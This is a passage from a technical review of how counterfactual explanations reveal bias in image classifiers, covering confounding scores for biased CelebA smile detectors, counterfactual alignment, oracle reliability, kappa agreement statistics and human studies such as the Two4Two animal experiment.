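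*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) also looks at groups separately, with a different score, CDS. Its smile classifier was trained on a CelebA sample with an exaggerated link between smiling and women. The average CDS was highest for smiling women and lowest for smiling men, which matches the direction of the planted bias. A single average over all faces would not have shown this difference.

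### Results for the biased and unbiased smile detectors

Singla and colleagues applied the metric to Progressive Exaggeration. They asked for faces that their detectors would score above 0.9 ("smiling") or below 0.1 ("not smiling"), and used an oracle they assumed to be perfect.

| Detector | Requested answer | Gender changed | Men among the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | smiling | 12% | 52% |
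| Biased | not smiling | 35% | 18% |
| Unbiased | smiling | 7% | 48% |
| Unbiased | not smiling | 8% | 47% |

Some gender changes occurred even with the unbiased detector, so part of the biased detector's rate is probably background error. Subtracting the unbiased detector's rate leaves 5 percentage points for adding a smile and 27 for removing one.

Subtracting the rate of accidental changes slightly underestimates the share of faces changed by the bias, because an accidental change can also undo a real one. If accidental changes happen independently at a rate *e*, and the bias changes a share *r* of the faces, the observed rate is *r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*e*. Solving for *r* gives 6% for adding a smile and 32% for removing one. By either method, removing a smile reveals far more of the bias than adding one.

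The shares of men help to explain these figures. According to Singla and colleagues, the unbiased detector's counterfactuals match the gender mix of the validation set, which suggests that about 48% of the original faces were men's. If the biased detector's counterfactuals started from the same mix, the changes would break down like this:

| Change made for the biased detector | Women who became men | Men who became women |
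|---|---|---|
| Adding a smile | 8% of all faces | 4% of all faces |
| Removing a smile | 2.5% of all faces | 32.5% of all faces |

By this estimate, the generator turned about two-thirds of the men into women when it removed their smiles, but only 15% of the women into men when it added a smile. The published figure of 35% therefore understates how often men changed gender, because about half the faces were already women's and did not have to change.

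Singla and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two directions. One possible reason is that the biased training data included unsmiling men. Suppose half the faces were smiling men, a quarter were unsmiling men, and a quarter were unsmiling women. Two-thirds of the men and none of the women would then be smiling, so a detector that relied only on gender would learn to give men a score of about 0.67 and women a score of 0.

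The generator would only need to make a man look like a woman to bring his score below 0.1. But making a woman look like a man would not bring her score above 0.9, so the generator would also have to add a smile, which might be enough without the gender change.

### Comparing the score with the detector's errors

Singla and colleagues treated a high score for the biased detector and a low one for the unbiased detector as the ideal result. Rodríguez and colleagues object that a detector trained on biased data may rely only partly on gender, in which case a very high score would overstate the bias. They therefore measured the bias of their own two detectors separately and compared the scores with the measured bias.

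Rodríguez and colleagues explain in their supplement that they calculated how much more accurate a detector was for one gender than for the other, first on smiling faces and then on unsmiling ones. They call this gap the "ground truth". If a detector recognised 95% of men's smiles but only 20% of women's, the gap would be 75 percentage points. A detector that relied only on gender would have a gap of 100, and one that was equally accurate for men and women would have a gap of 0. They say they averaged the gaps for smiling and unsmiling faces, but they list a separate figure for each.

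| | Biased: smiling | Biased: not smiling | Unbiased: smiling | Unbiased: not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 12% | 35% | 7% | 8% |
| xGEM with DiVE's architecture | 29% | 33% | 13% | 15% |
| DiVE | 22% | 36% | 10% | 7% |
| Measured gap in accuracy | 75% | 67% | 4% | 0% |

The figures for Progressive Exaggeration are identical to those Singla and colleagues published for the original detectors, so the measured gaps probably do not apply to them. The other two methods explain the new pair of detectors.

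Both methods gave the biased detector a higher score than the unbiased one in both directions. But the biased detector's scores were about 30% to 55% of its measured gap, while the unbiased detector's scores were above its own gap. The metric distinguishes the two detectors but understates the difference between them. After subtracting the unbiased detector's rates, DiVE's scores are 12 and 29 percentage points, and xGEM's are 16 and 18. The subtraction is more reliable here than for Progressive Exaggeration because each method used the same generator for both detectors.

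These results also make it hard to set a threshold. Joshi and colleagues proposed treating a classifier as confounded if its score exceeded a threshold *δ*. With Progressive Exaggeration, the biased detector scored 12% when the generator added smiles. With xGEM, an unbiased detector scored 13% and 15%. A threshold low enough to flag the biased detector would also flag the unbiased one, so an auditor would need a separate threshold for each generator.

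The accuracy gap is also an imperfect measure of reliance on gender. Beards might make men's smiles harder to see, which would create a gap even if the detector ignored gender. The gap also measures errors on real photographs, while the metric depends on how the generator changes the detector's answer. If a detector missed most women's ordinary smiles but recognised very broad ones, a generator could change its answer by giving every woman a very broad smile, and the metric would be 0 despite a large accuracy gap. The shortfall is good evidence that a low score does not rule out bias, but the exact ratio between the two numbers means little.

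Another DiVE result seems inconsistent with the detector's bias. For the biased detector, Rodríguez and colleagues report that 89% of the counterfactuals made to smile were men, although only 22% of the faces had changed gender. At least 67% of the original faces must then have been men's. But the detector should have classified the original faces as not smiling, and if it associates smiling with men, most of that group should have been women. The main paper and the supplement define the share of men differently, which may explain the discrepancy. The overall rates of gender change are safer to use than the share of men.

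An auditor with labels for both smiling and gender could calculate the accuracy gap directly, without a generator. The confounding metric is more useful when reliable smile labels are missing, because it needs only the gender of the original faces, an oracle and the detector's predictions. It also gives the auditor images to inspect.

### Measuring several correlations at once

The experiments so far involve one planted link, often a complete one. Jeanneret and colleagues wanted a score for the many partial links in CelebA. They also criticise the usual metric, which counts how many attributes a counterfactual changes. Researchers generally prefer a low count, so if a smile detector also relies on makeup and cheekbones, a method that reveals this will change more attributes and score worse than one that only edits the mouth.

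Their alternative, the correlation difference, uses an oracle that recognises all the labelled attributes. For each attribute *a*, they record how its answer changes between the original face *x* and the counterfactual *M*<sub>*q*</sub>(*x*):

*δ*<sub>*a*</sub>(*x*) = *O*<sub>*a*</sub>(*M*<sub>*q*</sub>(*x*)) − *O*<sub>*a*</sub>(*x*).

The subscript *q* stands for the target attribute, here smiling. The result is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if it stays the same. Across all the valid counterfactuals, they then calculate the correlation *c*<sup>*M*</sup><sub>*qa*</sub> between the changes in smiling and the changes in *a*. The score adds up how far these correlations differ from the correlations *c*<sub>*qa*</sub> between the dataset's labels:

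CD = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> |*c*<sub>*qa*</sub> − *c*<sup>*M*</sup><sub>*qa*</sub>|.

For example, suppose two of four counterfactuals add a smile and the other two remove one. One of the first two also adds lipstick, and one of the other two also removes it, so the changes are (1, 1, −1, −1) for smiling and (1, 0, −1, 0) for lipstick. Their correlation is 0.71. If the correlation between the labels is 0.30, lipstick adds the difference, 0.41, to the score, where lower is better.

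The calculation needs some counterfactuals that add a smile and some that remove one. If every face gained a smile, the change in smiling would always be 1, and its correlation with any other variable would be undefined.

DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE, with a longer search, scored 2.36. DiME's score works out to an average mismatch of about 0.06 for each of CelebA's 39 other attributes. This is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the score of a method that changed only the smile. Weng and colleagues later used the same measure to evaluate FastDiME.

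A more basic problem with the correlation difference as a test of explanations is that it compares the counterfactuals with correlations in the dataset, not all of which the classifier may use. If smiling and lipstick are correlated in CelebA but a smile detector ignores lipstick, a good explanation should leave the lipstick unchanged, and the correlation difference would penalise it for doing so. The measure could also reward a generator that had learned to add lipstick to smiling faces for reasons unrelated to the detector.

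### Counterfactual alignment

The outputs of many classifiers can be used together to measure the gap between what the data contain and what a single classifier uses. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) proposed an early version of this method, the Label Variation Score, in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*. It uses a separate classifier, or oracle, for each label and measures how much that oracle's output differs between the original and the counterfactual. A change to makeup would be expected to affect the lipstick oracle, but an effect on the smile oracle might point to a bias.

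The Label Variation Score measures differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical outputs and grows as they differ more. The divergence is symmetric, so a change in the probability of "man" from 0.1 to 0.9 gives the same result as a change from 0.9 to 0.1. The score can therefore show that gender changed, but not whether the faces became more masculine or more feminine.

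Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, kept the direction. They start with a face that a base classifier *f*<sub>*b*</sub> recognises as having some attribute, such as a smile. An encoder turns it into a code *z*<sub>0</sub>, and they shift the code in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest:

*z*<sub>*λ*</sub> = *z*<sub>0</sub> − *λ* ∂*f*<sub>*b*</sub>(*D*(*z*<sub>0</sub>))/∂*z*.

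*D* is the decoder that turns the code back into a picture. The program increases *λ* until the score has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again. It then runs other classifiers on the same pictures and calculates the relative change for each classifier *f*<sub>1</sub>:

relative change = [*f*<sub>1</sub>(*D*(*z*<sub>*λ*</sub>)) − *f*<sub>1</sub>(*D*(*z*<sub>0</sub>))] / [*f*<sub>*b*</sub>(*D*(*z*<sub>*λ*</sub>)) − *f*<sub>*b*</sub>(*D*(*z*<sub>0</sub>))].

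If the smile score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the "Male" score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is −0.3/−0.6 = 0.5. This would suggest that the smile detector responds to features that also make a face look male. A value near 0 means the "Male" score hardly changed, and a negative value means it changed in the opposite direction from the smile score.

Cohen and colleagues prefer this measure to correlation because correlation doesn't reflect the size of a change. If the "Male" score fell steadily from 0.80 to 0.79 as the smile disappeared, the correlation could be 1, while the relative change would be only 0.02. The measure also detects partial changes that the confounding metric misses.

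Cohen and colleagues applied the method to forty classifiers of CelebA attributes, using 400 images per attribute. Some results were unsurprising, such as the alignment of smiling with an open mouth and high cheekbones. Others differed from the correlations in the dataset. "Male" and "Big Nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the classifiers' predictions but had little alignment, so the classifiers did not seem to use one to predict the other. "Pointy Nose" and "Smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels but strongly aligned. Both findings would count as errors under a score based on dataset correlations, such as the correlation difference.

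#### The planted eyebrow test

To check that alignment can detect a known bias, Cohen and colleagues built a smile detector that also responded to arched eyebrows:

*f*<sub>biased</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>smiling</sub>(*x*) + 0.3 *f*<sub>arched eyebrows</sub>(*x*).

In the paper's example, the ordinary smile detector's counterfactual did not change the eyebrows, and the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01. The biased detector's counterfactual visibly changed the eyebrows, and the relative change was 0.97.

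The relative change of 0.97 means that the eyebrow score fell by almost as much as the combined score. The formula gives the eyebrow score a weight of only 0.3, so eyebrows contributed about 0.3 × 0.97 = 29% of the fall in the combined score, not 97%, and the smile contributed the other 71%. Relative change measures how much another attribute moved, which can be very different from how much the base classifier depends on it.

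The test was also easy, because Cohen and colleagues added the output of an eyebrow classifier to the detector and then looked for a change in the output of what was apparently the same classifier. A network that has learned a bias from its training data may use eyebrows in a way that a separate eyebrow classifier does not detect.

#### Biases learned from data

Tests on trained networks gave less dramatic results. One used photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background was linked to the type of bird. A standard water bird classifier had a relative change of 0.35 with a classifier of water backgrounds. A version trained with GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest error, had 0.25, and one trained with Just Train Twice had 0.42. The classifiers with lower relative change were better at separating the two types of bird when the usual link with the background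 was reversed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the GroupDRO version scored 0.92, the standard one 0.69 and the Just Train Twice version 0.65.

For a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, the relative change with "Male" was −0.052, and GroupDRO moved it to 0.025. The negative sign fits the link between blond hair and women, but the effect was tiny, with the "Male" score rising by only about 0.03 on average when the blond score fell by 0.6. Averages can hide larger effects, because faces that become more masculine cancel out those that become more feminine. An auditor should therefore look at the spread of the results and at the most extreme faces. Cohen and colleagues recommend using the method to find individual images, since some links appear only when a face has a particular combination of features.

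### Three possible causes of a gender change

When an oracle reports that a counterfactual has changed gender, there are three possible explanations. The detector may rely on gender, the generator may have changed it for reasons of its own training, or the oracle may be wrong. Each explanation calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Check | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The detector relies on gender | Switch to an unbiased detector, keeping the faces, generator and oracle the same | Gender changes become less common |
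| The generator changes gender by itself | Reconstruct the faces without asking for a change, then repeat the test with another generator | Gender changes in the reconstructions, or the rate depends on the generator |
| The oracle misreads gender | Ask people to judge the gender of the same counterfactuals | People disagree with the oracle |

#### Isolating the detector

xGEM and DiVE allow the first check, but Progressive Exaggeration does not, because it trains a separate generator for each detector.

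The comparison may not be completely fair even with a shared generator. The biased detector might need larger changes before its answer flips, and a generator tends to be less reliable the further it moves from a real face. Comparing counterfactuals that differ from their originals by similar amounts would reduce this problem.

A gender change can also affect a classifier's score through one of the small irregularities in the score that Bender and colleagues warn about, in which case it does not show that the classifier generally relies on gender. An auditor can test this by making a similar gender change to many other faces and checking whether their smile scores move in the same direction.

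#### Isolating the generator

The alignment method includes part of the generator check, because Cohen and colleagues compare each counterfactual with the decoder's reconstruction of the original face rather than with the photograph. If the encoder and decoder make a woman look slightly more masculine before any search begins, both pictures contain that error and it largely cancels out. The confounding metric compares the counterfactual with the photograph's label, so it counts this error as a gender change.

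A generator that reconstructs faces perfectly might still change their gender when it edits them. For example, it might make a woman look like a man whenever it adds a smile, because most of the smiling faces it was trained on were men's. If the unbiased detector's counterfactuals add smiles without changing gender, the generator can draw a smiling woman. Repeating the test with a second generator, trained on different faces, gives further protection against this error.

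A generator can also hide a bias. If it cannot draw a feature that the detector relies on, that feature will never appear in a counterfactual, and both the confounding metric and the relative change will be too low. Cohen and colleagues had this problem with the birds. Their generator could not easily change some features, probably because it was trained on a very broad range of images.

#### Isolating the oracle

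An oracle needs to be highly accurate on real photographs, and Rodríguez and colleagues report that theirs recognised gender perfectly. They based it on a network trained with VGGFace2, a large face-recognition dataset, and considered it less likely to share the smile detector's biases. But even an accurate oracle may misclassify counterfactuals, because they can be blurred or distorted in ways that real photographs are not.

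A second classifier, called an oracle, can provide a partial check. Hvilshøj and colleagues propose an oracle score, the share of counterfactuals for which the oracle and the classifier being explained agree about the target attribute. They assume that faint adversarial changes usually fool only one network, so agreement suggests a real change in the image. They acknowledge that the same changes might fool both networks, in which case the score could be more informative about the oracle than about the classifier.

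*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) replaces the single oracle with a committee of classifiers, which it describes as a cheap but imperfect substitute for human judgement. A committee reduces the effect of one network's quirks. But its members were trained on the same dataset as the classifier being explained, so they could all have learned the same misleading link. The forty attribute classifiers in the alignment study are even less independent, because they differ only in the weights of their final layer.

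Cohen and colleagues give an example of how a fault shared by two classifiers can mislead. Suppose a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both give lower scores to pictures of beaches. Turning a farm into a beach would lower both scores, so the classifiers would appear aligned even though the change had little to do with cows or chickens. Similarly, if a smile detector and a gender oracle both relied on lipstick, removing the lipstick could change both answers without making the person look like a man. Cohen and colleagues recommend using several classifiers of the same attribute, each trained on a different dataset.

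The most direct way to check the oracle is to compare its answers with people's. In the test with 20 people described earlier, which covered all forty CelebA attributes, their answers correlated with the oracle's at 0.37 for xGEM with DiVE's architecture and at 0.17 to 0.25 for the versions of DiVE. Rodríguez and colleagues cite the statistical significance of these correlations in support of the oracle, but significance means only that the agreement was better than chance. The oracle's answers accounted for just 3% to 14% of the variation in people's answers, based on the squared correlations.

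Rodríguez and colleagues made the test difficult on purpose, choosing half of the original photographs because the oracle was unsure about them (confidence of 0.4 or 0.6). Many of the attributes, such as "Attractive" or "Big Nose", are also matters of opinion. Agreement about gender would probably be much better, but the participants judged whichever attribute the classifier was meant to detect, so the test did not measure how well the oracle recognised gender in the smile detector's counterfactuals.

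A suitable test would show people a random sample of those counterfactuals and ask for each face's apparent gender, without showing them the oracle's answers. If 12% of the faces had changed gender, even a sample of 400 would usually estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points. That would be precise enough to tell whether misclassified faces could account for most of the difference between 35% and 8%, but barely enough for the difference between 12% and 7%.

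## What crowd workers saw in the smile detector's explanations

An oracle classifier can count gender changes in thousands of faces, but the counts don't show whether people notice those changes. Singla and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers looked at explanations from Progressive Exaggeration, including some made for the biased and unbiased smile detectors. The researchers collected eight votes on each item and used the majority answer.

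### Two easier tasks

Two of the three tasks tested whether workers could see the generator's changes. In the first, they compared two generated versions of a face and chose the one that looked younger or was smiling more. Each of 200 photographs had an easy pair, taken from opposite ends of the score range, and a hard pair, which could be much closer together. In the second, workers looked at explanations for four attributes, with 100 photographs for each, and identified which of age, smile, hairstyle or beard was changing.

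| Task | Majority answer correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which face is younger, easy pairs | 94% | 50% |
| Which face is younger, hard pairs | 73% | 50% |
| Which face is smiling more, easy pairs | 89.5% | 50% |
| Which face is smiling more, hard pairs | 66% | 50% |
| What is changing: smile | 99% | 25% |
| What is changing: beard | 87% | 25% |
| What is changing: age | 72% | 25% |
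| What is changing: bangs | 50% | 25% |

Workers almost always recognised a changing smile. They had the most trouble with bangs, which Singla and colleagues considered the most subtle change. In all these cases, the generator was supposed to change the attribute that workers had to recognise. A gender change in a smile detector's explanations is a side effect, and it may be strong, weak or absent.

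### "Smile" or "smile and gender"

For the bias test, Singla and colleagues made explanations of 200 photographs for each smile detector. They again asked crowd workers what was changing, but offered only two answers, "smile" and "smile and gender". The majority chose "smile and gender" for 25 of the biased detector's 200 explanations (12.5%) and for none of the unbiased detector's.

The paper lists the result as 93.75% accuracy at "bias detection", which sounds as if the workers nearly always found the bias. But Singla and colleagues counted "smile" as the correct answer for both detectors, because smiling was the target attribute. Workers therefore lost marks whenever they reported a gender change. The table compares their score with those of three imaginary groups:

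| Group of workers | Score on the biased detector | Score on the unbiased detector | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "smile" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reports gender for every biased explanation and no others | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "smile and gender" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The actual workers | 87.5% | 100% | 93.75% |

The 93.75% is not a detection rate, because workers who never noticed gender would have scored 100%, while workers who identified the biased detector every time would have scored only 50%. Singla and colleagues state both the scoring rule and the 12.5%, so a careful reader can work out what happened.

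Reversing the rule for the biased detector would not be fair either. If the generator added a smile to a man's face and he still looked like a man, "smile" was the right answer, even though the detector was biased. A fair score would need a separate correct answer for each explanation, based on whether the face's apparent gender changed.

The paper also does not say how four-to-four ties were counted. If they counted as "smile", the 12.5% covers only explanations for which at least five of the eight workers reported gender.

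### Why the agreement figures are so low

Singla and colleagues also measured how well the workers agreed with one another, using a statistic called kappa:

*κ* = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, here the share of vote pairs on the same item that match. *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share that would match by chance, given how common each answer is. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.09 for the biased detector's explanations and 0.02 for the unbiased detector's, compared with 0.35 when workers chose among four attributes.

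Kappa can be close to zero even when people almost always give the same answer. Suppose eight workers judge 100 explanations, and 40 of the explanations get one vote each for "smile and gender", while all other votes are for "smile". Two votes on the same explanation then match 90% of the time. But because 95% of all votes are for "smile", votes would match by chance 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so kappa is −0.05.

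The same thing happens in other fields. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, Smitmanis Lyle, Björkdahl and colleagues (2026) had eight people check 20 psychiatric records against a list of yes-or-no items. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet kappa was 0.027. On five others everyone gave the same answer for every record, so kappa was zero divided by zero and could not be calculated. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, all kappa-like measures have this problem when observed and chance agreement are both high.

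Some alternatives to kappa stay closer to the observed agreement. In *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* (Torsiello, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), three people checked 44 goats for lopsided udders. Observed agreement was 86% and Gwet's AC<sub>1</sub> was 0.84, but several versions of kappa were negative.

High observed agreement can be misleading too. *Reliability and Measurement Error* describes two radiologists who each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal but never choose the same ones. They agree on 95% of the X-rays because both call 190 normal, and Gwet's AC<sub>1</sub> would also be about 0.95. For a bias audit, it would be more useful to know how often a second worker also reports gender when the first one does; the equivalent figure for the radiologists is zero.

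The 0.02 for the unbiased detector is therefore not a concern, since there was little or no gender change for workers to agree on. The 0.09 for the biased detector is more of a concern, because it means that workers often disagreed about which explanations showed a gender change. Such reports were rare, but kappa would still have been 1 if all eight workers had reported gender for the same 25 explanations and no others.

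It also suggests that individual workers reported gender much more often than the majority did. Because the votes were so spread out, many explanations must have received a few votes for "smile and gender" without reaching a majority. By a rough calculation from the published figures, these votes made up between a fifth and a third of the total for the biased detector, and less than a tenth for the unbiased one. The calculation assumes that the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, the usual version for more than two raters, and that the chance of such a vote varied smoothly from one explanation to the next. The range covers both ways of counting ties.

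If this is right, the majority rule removed false alarms but also hid much of the evidence of bias. An auditor could instead compare the share of individual votes for each detector, or publish the vote counts so that others can.

### Did people do as well as the automated score?

Singla and colleagues say the workers detected the bias about as accurately as the oracle. The workers' 12.5% is close to the oracle's 12% for explanations that added a smile, but only about a third of the oracle's 35% for explanations that removed one.

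The right comparison depends on what the workers saw. Singla and colleagues describe a gradual progression, so workers probably saw several versions of each face. If these ran from the lowest smile scores to the highest, a worker could compare the two ends. The oracle classified 18% of the faces as men at the unsmiling end and 52% at the smiling end. If the same faces appeared at both ends, the oracle must have switched from woman to man for at least 34% of them. The workers' majority answer would then have identified little more than a third as many gender changes as the oracle did.

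The workers' majority reported no gender changes for the unbiased detector, whereas the oracle detected some. The gap between the biased and unbiased detectors was therefore 12.5 percentage points in the workers' reports, compared with the oracle's 5 points for adding a smile and 27 for removing one.

The workers and the oracle may also have picked out different explanations, even though their rates were similar. In a set of 200, the workers' 12.5% is 25 explanations and the oracle's 12% is 24. The workers' 25 could include all of the oracle's 24 or none of them. If the two sets were unrelated, they would have about three explanations in common. The paper does not report the overlap, and the human test by Rodríguez and colleagues does not settle the question, because they did not ask participants about gender changes.

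Workers' detection rate may have been low because the generator left gender almost unchanged, which would make "smile" a reasonable answer, or because it changed gender visibly and they missed it. Singla and colleagues say the changes for the biased detector were very subtle and covered large regions of the face, which is compatible with either explanation.

Mixing in faces with a known gender change, from slight to obvious, could separate the two causes. If workers recognised the obvious changes but seldom reported gender in the biased detector's explanations, the generator would be the more likely problem. The easy and hard pairs in the first task provided a similar check for smiles and age, but the bias test had none.

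People's judgements matter because auditors often have no suitable oracle. In their 2023 work on correcting classifiers with counterfactuals, Bender and colleagues used an oracle trained on more representative data than the classifier. They point out that such data are not available in practice, and that anyone who had them should use them to train the classifier itself. In one experiment, a person's feedback worked about as well as the oracle's. But that approach relies on someone with expertise in the task, so the result is weak evidence of how well crowd workers would do.

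### From one explanation to a verdict on the classifier

An auditor usually wants to know whether a detector is biased, not whether gender changed in a particular face. If a method shows the bias in one explanation out of eight, the auditor can still detect it by looking at enough explanations.

The workers' answers clearly differed between the two detectors. If reports of gender change had been equally likely for both, the chance that all 25 would be about the biased detector's explanations would be less than one in 33 million. This calculation treats the explanations as independent, which is not quite right if the same people judged many of them, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. The difference may not be due to the classifiers alone, because Progressive Exaggeration trained a separate generator for each detector.

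If each explanation has a 12.5% chance of being flagged as a gender change, the chance of at least one flag in *n* explanations is

1 − (1 − 0.125)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This reaches 95% at 23 explanations. The figure depends on several assumptions:

- The explanations are independent of one another and come from a random sample of faces like those in the study.
- Eight people vote on each one, so 23 explanations require 184 votes.
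- The true rate is 12.5%. With only 200 explanations, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 18%, which would put the number needed at between 16 and 34.

The auditor must also allow for false alarms. No flags in 200 explanations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, so a single flag could come from an unbiased detector:

| Explanations examined | Chance of at least one flag at 12.5% | Chance of at least one flag at 1.5% |
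|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 49% | 7% |
| 10 | 74% | 14% |
| 23 | 95% | 29% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 53% |

With 23 explanations, an unbiased detector could have up to a 29% chance of getting at least one flag. Requiring two flags would reduce this risk, but the auditor would then need 37 explanations for a 95% chance of catching the biased detector, and an unbiased detector with a 1.5% false-alarm rate would still fail about 11% of the time. An auditor who examines many explanations should therefore look at the share that people flag, because false alarms alone will eventually produce a few flags.

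A person working alone would find it harder to detect bias. By the rough estimate above, individual workers reported gender in up to a tenth of the unbiased detector's explanations, so a few such reports from one reviewer would be much weaker evidence of bias than a few majority decisions.

### How the test differed from a real audit

The workers had an advantage over most auditors because the question named gender, so they only had to decide whether that one attribute was changing. Someone asked an open question has to notice the heavier jaw or thinner eyebrows, recognise that together they amount to a change of gender, and think it worth reporting alongside the obvious smile. Naming gender could also have prompted workers to imagine changes, but the majority never reported one for the unbiased detector. The 12.5% is therefore probably higher than an open question would have produced with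 the same explanations.

The answer options also gave workers no way to report that only gender was changing, or that something else was, such as age or makeup. A worker who saw a woman's features become heavier but still thought she looked like a woman would presumably have answered "smile", even though the change could be useful evidence of the detector's bias.

The test was closer to a real audit in that the workers judged each explanation separately, without the matching explanation from the other detector beside it. Singla and colleagues say the bias is much easier to see when the two are side by side, as in their published examples. A viewer who saw only the biased detector's pictures might take a heavier jaw for part of the smile or a flaw in the generator.

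The researchers had the unbiased detector's results as a baseline. Without that baseline, they would have known that workers flagged 25 of 200 explanations, but not how many workers would flag for a detector that ignored gender. An auditor with only one detector could estimate this by mixing in faces edited only to add a smile, after checking that the edits had not changed gender. If workers flagged about 12.5% of those too, the flags would not be evidence of bias.

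## Whether explanations help people find a bias they were not told about

The crowd workers who judged the smile detector's explanations knew from the question that gender might be changing. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave people less of a hint by listing several visible attributes and asking which ones a classifier relied on. They also wanted to know whether explanations were better than looking at images alongside the classifier's outputs. They point out that Twitter users had discovered without any explanation method that Twitter's image-cropping program favoured white people.

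### Two animals and two planted biases

The classifier had to distinguish two made-up animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs slides inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leg position is at most 0.52 for a Peeky and at least 0.48 for a Stretchy. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally common, so leg position doesn't help tell them apart, and using another feature can improve the classifier's accuracy.

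Sixt and colleagues gave it two other things to use:

- **Colour** helped with the ambiguous animals. In the overlap, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Away from the overlap, the colours gradually became evenly mixed.
- **Block shape** went along with the legs without adding information. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly rounded ones, but near the overlap the shapes were evenly mixed.

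The background colour and the animal's posture had no link with the class.

According to *Two4Two* (2021), which introduced the animals, no existing dataset suited to human viewers had biases that researchers could control independently. Invented animals also keep participants' prior knowledge out of the experiment. With faces, participants' beliefs about how much men and women smile could influence their answers.

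A smile detector with a bias like the one in colour would judge broad smiles by the mouth and turn to gender for half-smiles.

### What the classifier relied on

Because a computer program draws the animals, Sixt and colleagues could redraw one with a single attribute changed and everything else identical, which face-editing software can only approximate. They compared the classifier's raw score, or logit, for the original and the redrawn animal. The logit is 0 when the classifier gives each class a 50% probability.

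| Attribute | Predictions that flipped | Median change in score | *R*² | Correct answer in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 | relevant |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 | relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 | relevant |
| Bending (posture) | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 | irrelevant |
| Sideways rotation (posture) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 | irrelevant |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 | irrelevant |

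A change of 0.89 in the score raises a 50% probability to 71%, and a change of 0.52 raises it to 63%. By this measure the background matters more than half as much as the colour. The two attributes differ in *R*², the share of the variation in score changes that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains. Making an animal bluer usually pushed the score towards Peeky, whereas changing the background pushed it in either direction.

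In this study, "irrelevant" therefore means that an attribute has no consistent effect on predictions, even if changing it flips some of them. The causal concept effect, which averages the signed changes, would also be close to zero for the background. A participant who called the background relevant was wrong by this standard, but the background did affect some predictions.

### Sorted images, counterfactuals and concepts

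Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, always with 50 images in ten rows of five:

- **Sorted images** were ordinary pictures arranged by the classifier's score, in columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, with "unsure" in the middle. This was the baseline, since it needs no explanation method.
- **Counterfactuals** showed one animal per row, altered step by step so that its score moved from one class to the other.
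- **Concept explanations** showed groups of images with highlighted regions. Each group stood for a pattern that a program had found inside the network.

The counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, which can run backwards as well as forwards. Running forwards, it turns an image *x* into a list of features *z* = *φ*(*x*) and computes the score **w** · *z* + *b*. To change the score, the method adds a multiple of the weights **w** to the features and runs the network backwards:

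*x̃* = *φ*<sup>−1</sup>(*z* + *α***w**)

The score then changes by exactly *α* **w** · **w**. The classifier itself generates the new image, whereas Progressive Exaggeration uses a separately trained generator, which could add changes that don't come from the classifier.

Sixt and colleagues recruited participants online, all fluent English speakers with academic degrees. Participants watched three tutorial videos, took comprehension tests and earned a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer. The researchers excluded 145 people who failed the tests or did not finish properly, and recruited replacements until they had 240 complete responses. They then dropped another 48 whose written answers showed serious misunderstanding or copying. The remaining 192 were probably more attentive than typical crowd workers.

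| Attribute | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted images (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All answers | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The table gives the share of correct answers, and guessing would produce 50%. The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but made them worse at dismissing the background. Both differences are significant (*p* = 0.033 for each, after correction for multiple tests), though Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons by attribute.

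When most attributes are irrelevant, false reports can outweigh the extra detections from counterfactuals. Suppose a person judges ten attributes, one like the colour and nine like the background. With counterfactuals, they have an 82% chance of finding the real bias but make about two false reports on average. With sorted images, they have a 59% chance and make 0.4 false reports on average. The advantage of sorted images would depend on the attributes, because people using them falsely reported posture much more often than the background.

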